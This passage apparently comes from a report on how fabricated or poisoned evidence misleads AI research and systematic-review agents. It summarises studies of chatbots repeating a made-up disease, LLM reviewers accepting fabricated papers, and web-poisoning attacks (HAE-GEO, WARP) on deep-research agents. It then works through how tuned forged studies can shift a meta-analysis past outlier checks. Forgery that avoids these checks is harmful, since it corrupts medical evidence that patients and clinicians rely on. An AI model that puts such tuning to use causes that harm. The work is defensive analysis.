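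By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania an intriguing and relatively rare condition, Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers were to questions that asked about symptoms without naming the disease. Some researchers also cited the preprints in their own papers. *Nature* reported the case in April 2026, and the preprint server has since removed both papers.

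This case involved early chatbots, and a few striking answers do not establish an error rate. The disease also had no genuine literature to contradict the preprints. But the case shows that a fabricated paper can spread even when nobody tries to make it convincing, especially if nobody else has written about the subject.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, tested whether AI models notice fabrication when their task is to judge a paper. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers with invented results, and three other OpenAI models reviewed them. The team set the threshold for acceptance using 200 real submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The reviewers accepted up to 82.0% of the fabricated papers, depending on the type of deception. They often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. When asked specifically to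 detect fabrication, they did barely better than guessing.

A review agent could fail in the same way at the appraisal step, recording doubts about a study but still rating its risk of bias as low if the paper describes sound methods. The reviewing models date from 2025 and could not check anything outside the paper. The provenance audit may have worked better partly because its agents looked for evidence elsewhere.

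### False corroboration and newer models

All three models in the experiment with doctored datasets now have successors. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two of the successors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, along with eight open models. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, concerns product recommendations rather than scientific studies. Agents search about 72,000 real web pages, plus 770 pages the team added to promote nonexistent brands.

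The false claim about each brand stayed the same while its presentation changed. At the first level, a page simply stated the claim. At the second, the claim appeared inside a natural-looking guide or review. At the third, it came with apparent support, such as ratings, certifications, reports and user feedback. The "fooled rate" is the share of runs in which the agent saw the fake brand and then endorsed it in its final answer, even weakly, such as by calling it "worth considering". The team tested each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned about false information.

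| Model and prompt | Bare claim | Claim in a guide or review | Claim with apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, cautious | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, cautious | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3, standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi-K3, cautious | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

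The newer models were still easy to mislead, but they were tested on a different task from their predecessors, so these rates cannot show whether they improved. The cautious prompt helped Claude and Kimi-K3 considerably but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-sol. The percentages are consistent with about 60 runs in each cell, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

Across all ten models, false support made unreliable evidence harder to recognise. Bi and colleagues scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they identified such evidence. With the standard prompt, the average score fell from 1.02 for bare claims to 0.33 for claims with apparent support. The pages with apparent support also looked more official, which may explain part of the drop.

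Agents did not check less when the false evidence was better. With the cautious prompt, they found independent evidence about the brand in about 17% of runs at every level, compared with about 2% under the standard prompt. Yet they endorsed the fake brand in 28.6% of runs at the first level and 38.6% at the third. In 23 runs with the cautious prompt, an agent visibly accepted the false claim and later found independent evidence, and in 17 of these it dropped the brand. Agents usually corrected themselves when they found such evidence, but they seldom looked for it. This suggests a somewhat different problem from the one in Bi and colleagues' conclusion, that verification rarely leads to recovery. The numbers are too small to tell whether false support made correction less likely.

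More deliberation also helped. When Bi and colleagues switched on explicit reasoning in two open models, the fooled rate fell by 9 to 20 percentage points.

False corroboration could be especially effective in a meta-analysis, where agreement between studies increases confidence in the result. Several forged studies that agree with one another can keep the heterogeneity estimate low and narrow the confidence interval.

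### Small edits to pages that agents already read

An adversary may only need to add text to an existing web page. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that agents return to the same few pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, for many differently worded questions on a topic. Their attack, WARP, adds a short passage to one of these pages to promote something that does not exist.

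The team tested WARP on three open research systems, altering the search results inside the experiment so that no false text reached the public web. When the team added one sentence to one page per topic, the systems received the altered text in 57% to 76% of runs, and 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented product or service. In a separate test with whole discussion threads, the false passage made up less than 4% of the text retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread named the invented product or service.

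Zhang and colleagues also tried 460 questions about medical supplements, mostly substances without regulatory approval. In 10% of its reports, one of the systems recommended a compound that does not exist. In the main test, questions about weight-loss supplements almost never led to an editable page that the attack could use, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominated the results. A systematic review that accepts only trials would be similarly protected from Reddit comments, but not from forged preprints.

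Filters that look for odd writing did not help. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods that measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because some older attacks used garbled text. The false passages were more fluent than the genuine posts, so a filter that removed strange text would have discarded real comments and kept the fake ones. A forged abstract written by a language model would probably pass a style check for the same reason. Reports that named the invention also remained very similar to the unaltered reports on the same question, so the output showed little sign of tampering.

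The three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so newer agents may be more resistant. The team did not attack OpenAI's or Google's commercial research products, because that would have meant publishing false content. They found that 12.1% of the sources Gemini Deep Research cited were pages with user-generated content, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences, including WARP and HAE-GEO, and found none that tested a commercial research product end to end.

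### Weak and retracted studies

An agent that gives poor studies too much weight is likely to do the same with forged ones. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each model received the studies behind a conclusion and had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions.

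Models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, because the models tended to choose a more definite answer. They also did worse when the reviewers had rated the evidence less certain. The pattern remained when Polzak and colleagues told the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence. The researchers conclude that models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings.

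Part of the evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek V3 itself decided which sources agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, by answering the question from each source alone. It answered 92.45% of questions correctly when every source agreed and only 41.21% when none did. For a question with only one source, "agreement" meant that the model had already given the right answer from the same material. A low score might also reflect difficulty combining several results rather than reliance on bad ones. The models' tendency to avoid answering "uncertain" is more direct evidence, and it would help an adversary who wants a confident answer. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the test did not include a separate risk-of-bias step, which many review agents have.

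Retracted papers are a simpler test because their unreliability is on public record. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly said the article had not been retracted, and when they were right, the reasons they gave were often wrong. They seldom made the opposite mistake. Among 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they falsely claimed a retraction 28 times when given titles and abstracts, and 55 times when given the full text.

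A review agent can avoid most of these errors by looking up every study in a retraction database. This takes little effort and does not rely on the model's memory, but it does not catch newly injected studies.

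## How far can a few injected studies move a pooled estimate?

Once a false study has passed search, screening and appraisal, its influence depends on the pooling formula. For the fixed-effect method, that influence has an exact expression. Let W_H be the total weight of the honest studies and M_H their weighted mean, and let W_I and M_I be the same quantities for the injected studies. The pooled mean of all the studies is

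M = (W_H M_H + W_I M_I) / (W_H + W_I)

and subtracting M_H gives the shift that the adversary causes:

shift = [W_I / (W_H + W_I)] × (M_I − M_H)

The shift in the pooled estimate equals the injected studies' share of the total weight multiplied by their distance from the mean of the honest studies. The adversary controls the share through the claimed standard errors and the distance through the forged estimates. An adversary can shift the estimate by 0.15 with half the weight and an effect 0.30 from the honest mean, or with a tenth of the weight and an effect 1.50 from it.

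### Ten honest trials and two injections

The eight trials used earlier show a benefit. An adversary's contribution is easier to see when there is no benefit to begin with, so this second example uses ten honest trials of a treatment with no effect. Their estimates are −0.30, −0.20, −0.15, −0.05, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. Each has a standard error of 0.20, about what a trial would have with 100 participants split between two groups. The pooled effect is 0, with a standard error of 0.063.

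In the crude injection, the adversary adds one study with an estimate of 1.0 and a claimed standard error of 0.10, as if it had about 400 participants. In the tuned injection, the adversary adds three studies with the same claimed standard error. Each has an estimate of 0.30, which is no higher than the highest honest result.

The random-effects rows below use the DerSimonian-Laird method given earlier. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* derives it by setting Q equal to its expected value.

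| Step | Honest trials only | Crude injection | Tuned injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fixed-effect weight, Σw | 250 | 350 | 550 |
| Fixed-effect mean (standard error) | 0 (0.063) | 0.286 (0.053) | 0.164 (0.043) |
| Q | 7.75 | 79.2 | 20.0 |
| Q expected by chance, k − 1 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Σw − Σw²/Σw | 225 | 303.6 | 484.1 |
| τ² | 0 | 0.228 | 0.0166 |
| New weight of each honest trial | 25 | 3.73 | 17.7 |
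| New weight of each injected study | – | 4.20 | 37.6 |
| Random-effects mean (standard error) | 0 (0.063) | 0.101 (0.155) | 0.117 (0.059) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.124 to 0.124 | −0.203 to 0.405 | 0.002 to 0.232 |

Under the fixed-effect method, both injections make a treatment that does nothing appear to have a highly significant benefit. Under random effects, the crude study moves the mean about a third as far as it does under fixed effect, and the result is not significant. The tuned studies move the mean slightly further than the crude one, and their result is significant at the 5% level.

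### Why exaggeration backfires under random effects

The difference comes from how the injected studies affect Q. If they all report the same estimate, they add

(M_I − M_H)² × W_H W_I / (W_H + W_I)

to it. The shift in the mean grows in proportion to the distance, but Q grows with the square of the distance. The crude study adds 71.4 to Q and the three tuned studies add only 12.3 between them, although they have three times its fixed-effect weight.

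A large Q produces a large τ², which evens out the weights. The crude study's weight falls from 28.6% to 10.1%, barely more than an equal share among the eleven studies, and the confidence interval widens. The tuned studies keep 39.0% of the weight. They agree perfectly with one another, so they disagree only with the honest trials. Each one also raises the Q expected by chance by 1, which makes some of that disagreement look like chance.

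In this example, a single injected study with a claimed standard error of 0.10 cannot make the random-effects result significant, whatever its estimate. Two identical studies cannot either, but three can. Three studies with estimates of 0.20 give a smaller pooled effect (0.101) than three with estimates of 0.30, but the result is statistically stronger because τ² is almost zero.

This matters because there are better methods than DerSimonian-Laird. *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* notes that recent critics have found DerSimonian-Laird intervals too narrow. Deeks and colleagues describe the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, which usually widens the interval to allow for uncertainty about τ². Cochrane's software prompts reviewers to use it when the estimate of τ² is above zero and there are more than two studies. The next table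 gives the 95% intervals for three versions of the attack, all with claimed standard errors of 0.10.

| Injected studies | DerSimonian-Laird | Restricted maximum likelihood | Restricted maximum likelihood, adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three at 0.30 | 0.002 to 0.232 | −0.005 to 0.232 | −0.013 to 0.240 |
| Four at 0.30 | 0.035 to 0.246 | 0.028 to 0.246 | 0.018 to 0.256 |
| Three at 0.20 | 0.011 to 0.191 | 0.014 to 0.191 | 0.003 to 0.202 |

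The newer methods withstand the original three injected studies, but only narrowly. An adversary who knows which method the reviewers will use can get around it by adding a fourth study or, more easily, by having the three report smaller effects.

Random effects also help an adversary who forges small studies. If τ² is 0.10, a forged trial with 25 participants and a standard error of 0.40 has 54% of the weight of a trial with 100 participants, compared with 25% under the fixed-effect method. Four forged trials of 25 people would together have about twice the weight of one forged trial of 100, and small trials may attract less scrutiny. As τ² grows, the combined weight of forged studies depends more on their number and less on their claimed precision.

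### Can one study be enough?

Young and Kindzierski (2021) argue in *Standard meta-analysis methods are not robust* that "even one extreme base study value can overwhelm standard methods of combination". They infer this from the formulas. Their two worked examples, on air pollution and red meat, are about selective analysis across many studies and do not isolate the effect of a single study.

The claim is correct for Fisher's method of combining p-values, one of the two methods they discuss. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) over all the studies, and a high total counts as evidence that at least one study found a real effect. The ten honest trials contribute 16.7, the crude study contributes 105, and the 5% threshold for eleven studies is 33.9. Adding any single study with a p-value below about 0.0002 to the ten honest trials would push the total past that threshold.

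With DerSimonian-Laird pooling, one study can move the mean as far as the adversary likes, but the confidence interval also widens. If the crude injected study claimed an effect of 10, the random-effects mean would be 0.91, with an interval from about −2.0 to 3.8. A reader who looked at the interval would learn only that the studies disagree. A review agent that reports the mean in its summary without the interval would lose this protection.

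An adversary can still hide an effect with one extreme study. If we add a study at −0.50, with the same standard error as the larger trials, to the eight trials introduced earlier, the random-effects mean falls from 0.29 to 0.22 and the interval widens to between −0.02 and 0.45. Most of the estimated benefit remains, but it is no longer statistically significant. The fixed-effect estimate falls further, to 0.15, but stays significant (0.07 to 0.23). Using random effects therefore makes it harder for one extreme study to create a false effect but easier for it to hide a real one, much as the retracted trial did in the letrozole meta-analysis.

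An adversary limited to one study can also create a false pooled effect by reporting a small effect from a very large sample. Suppose the forged trial reports an effect of 0.07 with a standard error of 0.03, which implies about 4,400 participants. Adding it to the ten honest trials gives a pooled effect of 0.057 (0.004 to 0.110). The estimate of τ² is zero under both DerSimonian-Laird and restricted maximum likelihood, so random effects offer no protection. A large trial that finds a small benefit after ten small, inconclusive ones would look quite ordinary.

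This seems to conflict with *Graphical augmentations to the funnel plot*, in which Langan and colleagues (2012) found that one more study, however large, may have very little effect on a meta-analysis's statistical significance. The difference lies in how much the honest trials disagree. When τ² is positive, a study's random-effects weight cannot exceed 1/τ², even if its claimed standard error is close to zero. In the eight-trial example, that limit is about a quarter of the total weight, as long as τ² does not change. The ten trials agree slightly more closely than chance alone would predict, so their estimated τ² is zero and no such limit applies until the added trial creates some disagreement. Reviews whose studies agree well can therefore be the easiest to move with one large forged trial, even though they look the most trustworthy.

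An adversary could use published code to do these calculations. Langan and colleagues designed charts to help researchers plan new trials, showing which combinations of a new study's estimate and standard error would change a meta-analysis's statistical significance. *Exploring graphical approaches to assess the impact of an additional trial* (Robinson, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) extends the charts to decisions about whether a treatment is worth its cost. Under random effects, a new study changes every other study's weight, so no simple formula gives the combinations that would change the conclusion, and the paper's published code tries each one in turn. A grid of 10,000 combinations took 3.3 seconds on an ordinary computer.

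Their example, on drugs to prevent influenza, also shows why a shift of a given size can change the decision in one review but not in another. The pooled relative risk is 0.28. If the health service would pay £260.08 for each extra day of healthy life, the drugs and no treatment come out exactly equal, and any new trial, however imprecise, changes the decision. If the service would pay only £250, a trial must be fairly precise or very favourable to make the drugs worthwhile.

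A high threshold therefore gives some protection. If doctors would use a treatment only when its pooled effect was at least 0.20, the forged trial of 4,400 people would not change their decision. Injected studies with an effect of 0.30 would need two-thirds of the fixed-effect weight to reach that threshold, or about twice as many claimed participants as all ten honest trials combined.

### Claimed precision

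Inverse-variance weighting relies on the standard error to measure a study's real uncertainty. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, show that the standard error can understate that uncertainty even without forgery. Researchers analysing observational data must choose how to group related observations and which variables to adjust for, and these choices can shrink the standard error. A researcher with a small, non-significant effect may choose the analysis that makes the estimate look precise, and the meta-analysis then gives it too much weight.

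Irsova and colleagues simulated studies that overstate their precision. With enough overstatement, a simple unweighted average was less biased than several methods designed to correct publication bias, including some that beat the simple average when reported precision was accurate. A random-effects model would give the same unweighted average if τ² were infinite.

MAIVE is meant to correct for spurious precision by replacing each study's reported variance with the variance predicted from its sample size. It makes this prediction by regressing the squared standard errors of the studies in the pool on 1/N, where N is the number of participants. In 71% of 239 meta-analyses where sample size predicted the variance very well, MAIVE's estimate was closer to zero than the estimate from PET-PEESE, a standard correction. This would be expected if spurious precision had inflated the published results,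 but the true effects are unknown.

MAIVE would expose a forger who claimed a standard error of 0.10 from 100 participants, but not one who claimed the same standard error from 400. The method assumes, as Irsova and colleagues acknowledge, that researchers have not chosen the sample size to suit the result. It would fail completely in the ten-trial example, because the honest trials all have the same size and variance, so the injected studies alone would determine the fitted relationship between size and variance. *Estimation of heterogeneity variance based on a generalized Q statistic in meta‐analysis* suggests basing the weights in Q on the number of participants in each group instead of on reported variances, but an adversary can invent those numbers just as easily.

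Raw data allow a more reliable check, since a reviewer can recalculate the standard error and look for copied participant records. A forger would then have to fabricate a convincing spreadsheet as well as a paper.

### Capping the weights

A reviewer can instead cap each study's weight, whatever precision it reports. If no study exceeds a share c of the total weight, m injected studies can shift the pooled mean by at most m × c times their distance from the mean of the honest studies. Setting a minimum standard error has a similar effect.

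In the ten-trial example, a floor of 0.20 cuts the crude injection's fixed-effect mean from 0.286 to 0.091, which is no longer significant. The three tuned studies give a random-effects mean of 0.069 (−0.044 to 0.182). An adversary who keeps to estimates of 0.30 now needs six studies instead of three to reach significance with DerSimonian-Laird. Four would be enough if each reported an effect of 0.60, but that is twice the highest honest result and more likely to attract attention.

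A cap makes estimates less precise in reviews with no injected studies, because it discards real information from large trials. The table compares the fixed-effect standard error under three rules for the eight-trial example.

| Rule | Standard error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights (100 for large trials, 25 for small) | 0.0447 | – |
| No weight above 50 | 0.0471 | 5% |
| Equal weights | 0.0559 | 25% |

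A moderate cap loses little precision here because the trials differ only fourfold in size. The loss is much greater when one genuine trial supplies most of the evidence. With nine trials of 100 people and one of 2,500, equal weights would make the standard error 75% larger, equivalent to discarding about two-thirds of the data. Equal weights also let an adversary gain influence by injecting many tiny studies, so they work best alongside a minimum study size.

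A similar trade-off appears in federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested rules for combining hospitals' contributions when some may be corrupt. In a skin-lesion dataset, one of six centres held 53.4% of the training images. Weighting by sample size let that centre determine the result of a median, a rule chosen for its resistance to outliers. When the centre turned malicious, the attack lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points under the weight-dependent rules, compared with 2.3 to 3.8 points under rules that counted each hospital once. Losing the centre's genuine data also lowered accuracy under both kinds of rule, by another 7.5 to 10.4 points for the unweighted rules.

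The three tuned studies hold 54.5% of the fixed-effect weight, slightly more than that centre's share of the images. A cap removes this dominance, but the adversary can still choose the effect an injected study reports. A single study with an effect of 10 would move the equally weighted mean of the ten trials to 0.91, so a cap needs to be paired with a limit on extreme estimates.

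## Which injected studies do outlier and influence checks catch?

Outlier checks reliably catch a single injected study with an extreme result. They can miss several false studies that report similar results, and may flag a genuine study instead.

Viechtbauer and Cheung (2010) adapted the standard outlier and influence checks from linear regression for meta-analysis. Each check leaves out one study, pools the rest and measures what changes. An outlier is a study whose result lies far from the others, and an influential study is one whose removal changes the pooled result. An outlier can have little influence. *Plot of Influence Diagnostics*, a page on the website of the widely used meta-analysis package metafor, shows a dataset in which three studies lie far from the rest but only two of them strongly affect the result.

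### The formulas

Let M₋ᵢ and τ²₋ᵢ be the pooled estimate and the heterogeneity estimate without study *i*. The externally studentised residual, or deleted residual, is

tᵢ = (Yᵢ − M₋ᵢ) / √(vᵢ + τ²₋ᵢ + Var(M₋ᵢ))

The studentized deleted residual is a study's distance from the mean of the other studies, divided by the typical size of that distance for a study from the same distribution. Leaving the study out prevents it from pulling the mean towards itself or inflating τ². The usual cut-offs are −1.96 and 1.96, and a genuine study falls outside them about 5% of the time.

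Three other measures concern influence. With hᵢ as the study's share of the total weight, they are

DFFITSᵢ = (M − M₋ᵢ) / √(hᵢ(vᵢ + τ²₋ᵢ))

Cook's distance = (M − M₋ᵢ)² / Var(M)

Covariance ratio = Var(M₋ᵢ) / Var(M)

DFFITS and Cook's distance both measure how much removing a study changes the pooled estimate, but they scale the change differently. A covariance ratio below 1 means that removing the study makes the pooled estimate more precise.

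Quantargo's *Outlier and Influential Case Diagnostics for 'rma.uni' Objects*, a copy of metafor's documentation, gives cut-offs for a pool of k studies. A study counts as influential if its DFFITS is beyond 3/√(k − 1), its Cook's distance is above about 0.455, or its weight is more than 3/k of the total. The documentation calls these cut-offs "(somewhat) arbitrary".

### Masking and swamping in the ten-trial example

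The table shows the results of the checks on the ten honest trials of a useless treatment and on three of the attacks from the previous section: the crude study (an effect of 1.0), the three tuned studies (0.30 each) and the single forged trial of about 4,400 people (0.07). The last column shows the results for the honest trial with the lowest effect when the pool includes the tuned studies. All values use DerSimonian-Laird pooling.

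| Measure | Cut-off | Crude study | Each tuned study | Large forged trial | Honest trial at −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted residual | beyond ±1.96 | 8.45 | 1.19 | 1.00 | −2.05 |
| DFFITS | beyond ±0.95 (11 studies) or ±0.87 (13) | 3.18 | 0.47 | 2.11 | −0.80 |
| Cook's distance | above 0.455 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 4.44 | 0.54 |
| Share of weight | above 27% (11 studies) or 23% (13) | 10% | 13% | 82% | 6% |
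| Covariance ratio | below 1 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 5.44 | 0.80 |
| τ² with the study, then without | – | 0.228, 0 | 0.0166, 0.0172 | 0, 0 | 0.0166, 0.0074 |
| Pooled estimate without the study (standard error) | – | 0 (0.063) | 0.089 (0.063) | 0 (0.063) | 0.160 (0.053) |

The crude study fails the residual check by a wide margin, and removing it eliminates all the heterogeneity. But it narrowly passes the Cook's distance check, because that measure divides by the variance of the pooled estimate with the study included, and the crude study makes this variance six times as large. An agent that relied on Cook's distance alone would miss the most obvious forgery in the example.

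Each tuned study passes every check because removing it leaves the other two in place, so the mean stays high and the heterogeneity hardly changes. Statisticians call this masking. The covariance ratio even makes the tuned studies look valuable, because the pooled estimate is less precise without them.

The honest trial at −0.30 is beyond the cut-off for both residual and Cook's distance. Its residual was only −1.58 before the attack, but the tuned studies moved the mean away from it. This is swamping, in which false studies make an honest one look like the outlier. Deleting that trial raises the false effect from 0.117 to 0.160 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.263). Using restricted maximum likelihood changes little, with residuals of about 1.2 for each tuned study and −1.98 for the honest trial.

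Masking can hide even crude forgeries. If the adversary injects three copies of the crude study instead of one, the residual of each copy falls from 8.45 to 1.47 (or 1.80 with restricted maximum likelihood). The copies also pass the checks on DFFITS, Cook's distance, weight and the covariance ratio. The attack still doesn't produce a significant result, because the confidence interval becomes too wide.

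The large forged trial has an unremarkable residual but clearly high influence. A reviewer would learn that one trial decides the answer, but not whether it is forged, because an honest trial of the same size with the same result would have identical scores. metafor's *GOSH Plot* describes a real case in which small trials suggested that intravenous magnesium prevented deaths after a heart attack, but the very large ISIS-4 trial found no reduction. A rule that deleted influential studies could have discarded ISIS-4, the largest trial on the question.

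### What leaving out one study adds

The leave-one-out estimates are useful even when no study looks unusual. With three tuned studies, the pooled effect is 0.117 and barely significant. Removing any one of them lowers it to 0.089, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.213. This interval includes zero, so a reader can see that the finding's significance depends on a single study.

The warning doesn't identify the false studies, though. Removing any one of 7 of the 13 studies makes the result non-significant, and those 7 include all four honest trials with positive estimates. Any honest meta-analysis close to the significance threshold would look similar.

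An adversary can remove the warning by adding more studies. With five tuned studies, the pooled effect is 0.161 (standard error 0.050). Removing one of them lowers it to 0.141 (0.054), and none of the 15 possible single deletions makes the result non-significant. Four tuned studies would barely be enough, since removing one would leave the lower end of the interval at 0.002.

Influence checks can be extended to remove several studies at once, and *Model Checking in Meta-Analysis* (2020) covers diagnostics that do this. In the five-study attack, removing three of the false studies makes the result non-significant. The reviewer doesn't know which three to remove, so a full check has to try every set of that size, as certification methods do.

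### Pooling every subset

Olkin, Dahabreh and Trikalinos proposed the GOSH plot (graphical display of study heterogeneity) in 2012. A program pools every possible subset of the studies under the fixed-effect method, then plots each subset's estimate against a measure of its heterogeneity. According to the metafor documentation, the estimates should form one roughly symmetric cloud if the studies agree. Two or more clusters suggest outliers or distinct groups of studies.

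In the ten-trial example, one crude study splits the plotted subset estimates into two groups. Every subset that contains it has an estimate of at least 0.28, while all but one of the others are at 0.25 or below. The same gap appears with three copies of the crude study, so the plot shows a masked attack that the residuals don't.

The plot of subset estimates works less well against the tuned studies. Estimates from subsets without a tuned study centre on zero, and those from subsets with one, two or three tuned studies centre on roughly 0.13, 0.18 and 0.21. These groups overlap, so the plot would show one lopsided cloud instead of separate clusters. A careful reader might investigate the lopsidedness, but real differences between trials could also cause it.

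The size of a cluster also does not indicate which studies are false. When three studies are injected, seven-eighths of all subsets contain at least one of them, so the larger cluster is the contaminated one. The number of subsets doubles with each added study, from 8,191 for 13 studies to over a billion for 30, so large reviews must use a random sample of subsets.

### Better thresholds

The cut-off of 1.96 is an approximation that may be poor when there are few studies. *Bootstrap-Calibrated Outlier Detection and Influence Diagnostics for Meta-Analysis* (Noma, Maruo and Gosho, 2026) replaces it with a threshold calculated for each study. For each one, their software fits the random-effects model to the other studies and simulates many sets of results from that model (2,000 by default), keeping the reported variances. It then computes the study's deleted residual in each simulated set. The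 middle 95% of these values is the range to expect if the study belongs with the rest.

One example pools 23 results on spinal manipulation for chronic back pain, scored from 0 to 100. One result has a residual of −5.10, outside its calibrated range of −1.98 to 1.91. Removing it reduces the between-study variance (τ²) from 104 to 39 and shrinks the pooled difference from −3.18 points to −1.61. Neither pooled difference is statistically significant, so the outlier affects the size of the estimate more than the conclusion. The ordinary cut-off of ±1.96, which is close to the calibrated limits, would have flagged the same result.

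Calibration does little against masking, because the simulations start from a model fitted to the remaining studies, which in the tuned attack include the other two false ones. The residual of 1.19 would probably stay well within the calibrated range, while the honest trial's −2.05 could fall on either side of the limit.

A stricter threshold helps with swamping. If a reviewer tests 13 honest studies at the 5% level, at least one will fail by chance about half the time. *Strengthening women's empowerment and gender equality in fragile contexts*, a systematic review, corrects for the number of studies tested. Its rule would put the cut-off at 2.89 for 13 studies, so the honest trial would pass and a lone crude study would still fail. The tuned studies would pass by an even wider margin.

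Meng, Wang and colleagues (2024) address masking in *Sensitivity analysis with iterative outlier detection for systematic reviews and meta-analyses*. When only one study is left out, other outliers can distort how far it appears to deviate, so they propose an iterative method to reduce the distortion. In their simulations, it detected outliers more accurately than the conventional procedure and left less bias after removing them. Those results do not establish how it would perform against studies chosen to resemble the honest ones. In the tuned attack, the three false studies agree perfectly and hold more than half the fixed-effect weight, so a method that looks for a consistent core of studies might treat them as that core.

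### Detection rates in simulations

Halder (2023), in *Outlier Detection Methods for Meta-analyses of Site-specific Effect Estimates*, simulated meta-analyses of 10, 20 or 30 results with one or two outliers. The deleted residual was the most accurate of four methods, with a median accuracy of 89.9%. However, accuracy normally counts the ordinary studies that a method correctly leaves unflagged, so a method that never flagged anything would still score between 80% and 97% in these conditions.

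Halder also summarises two earlier simulations with three outliers, which reached opposite conclusions. In one, on multi-site trials, residuals and a related likelihood test did best. Their success rates were above 90% when heterogeneity was low, but Halder doesn't make clear whether success means finding all three outliers or at least one. The chance of finding several outliers fell as heterogeneity increased and as the outliers moved further from the other results. Masking would make more distant outliers harder to find in this way, because extreme studies inflate τ² and make one another look less unusual.

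In the other simulation, which covered diagnostic test accuracy, the checks based on changes in variance did better and found at least two of the three outliers more than 80% of the time. Halder attributes the disagreement to differences in the simulated conditions. In Halder's own simulation, the outliers came from a distribution with a shifted mean. An adversary who calculates the residual before choosing the forged result is harder to catch, so these detection rates are probably too optimistic for a deliberate attack.

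### Errors and careless fraud

Outlier and influence checks are still worth running on every review because they need only the estimates and standard errors the agent has already extracted, and a computer can quickly refit the model leaving out one study at a time.

Outlier and influence checks are particularly good at exposing mistakes. Cochrane's handbook gives the example of a reviewer who enters a standard error where the software expects a standard deviation, which makes the study's confidence interval far too narrow and the review appear to have severe heterogeneity. In *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026) report that in their experience highly influential estimates are often typing or transcription errors. Review agents make extraction errors too, so a large residual is a good reason to reread the paper.

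Careless fraud can also stand out. The potentially fraudulent ivermectin trial in Hill's reanalysis has a deleted residual of about −3.2 against the trials at low risk of bias, calculated from the published intervals and assuming no heterogeneity among those trials. A routine check could have prompted someone to request the raw data earlier. The residual would have been smaller in a pool with other weak trials that also reported large benefits.

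### Why an agent should not delete studies automatically

Some reviewers remove the studies that a program flags. In *The Effects of Combined Cognitive-Physical Interventions on Cognitive Functioning*, the reviewers removed the outliers they had detected before running the meta-analysis. For the follow-up results, the software flagged every result from one study for deletion, but the reviewers relied on their own inspection of the plots instead. An online tutorial, *Detecting outliers & influential cases*, shows how to automate a filter that drops any study whose confidence interval doesn't overlap the pooled one. In its example, dropping the eight studies that fail barely changes the estimate, from 0.24 to 0.22, but narrows the interval from 0.16–0.32 to 0.17–0.27. The tutorial uses the filter as a sensitivity analysis, but an agent could report only the narrower result.

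Havranek and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by applying four rules to 358 behavioural-science meta-analyses, each with at least ten estimates. Three rules delete studies: the one with the largest effect, those with a deleted residual beyond 3, or those with a large DFBETAS (a close relative of DFFITS). The fourth winsorises the results, pulling the most extreme ones in to the 5th and 95th percentiles. They pooled each meta-analysis in two ways.

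The median change in the pooled effect was never more than 0.047 standard deviations. But in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one rule changed whether the result was statistically significant under at least one pooling method. Almost all of these results were already close to the significance threshold. Across all combinations of meta-analysis and pooling method, 55 results changed, 36 of them from non-significant to significant. Including meta-analyses with as few as five estimates raised the share of results that changed from 7.7% to 13.5%.

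Two of the four rules would help the adversary in the tuned attack. The DFBETAS rule would delete the honest trial at −0.30 and keep all three false studies. Winsorising would move that trial's estimate to −0.24 and leave the false studies unchanged.

Repeated deletion makes the damage worse. Suppose an agent deletes any study with a residual beyond 1.96, pools the rest and checks again. In the attack with five tuned studies, it first deletes the honest trial at −0.30 and then the one at −0.20. It keeps the next honest trial, which has a residual of −1.95. By then the false effect has risen from 0.161 to 0.232 (standard error 0.038), and the agent has deleted two of the ten honest trials and none of the false ones. An adversary who knows the rule can therefore get the agent to exclude honest trials that the adversary couldn't remove directly.

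Asking the agent to justify each exclusion is a weak safeguard. Cochrane's handbook warns that excluding studies because of their results may introduce bias, and that reviewers can nearly always find some characteristic that sets a study apart. A language model could cite such a characteristic for any study it was told was an outlier.

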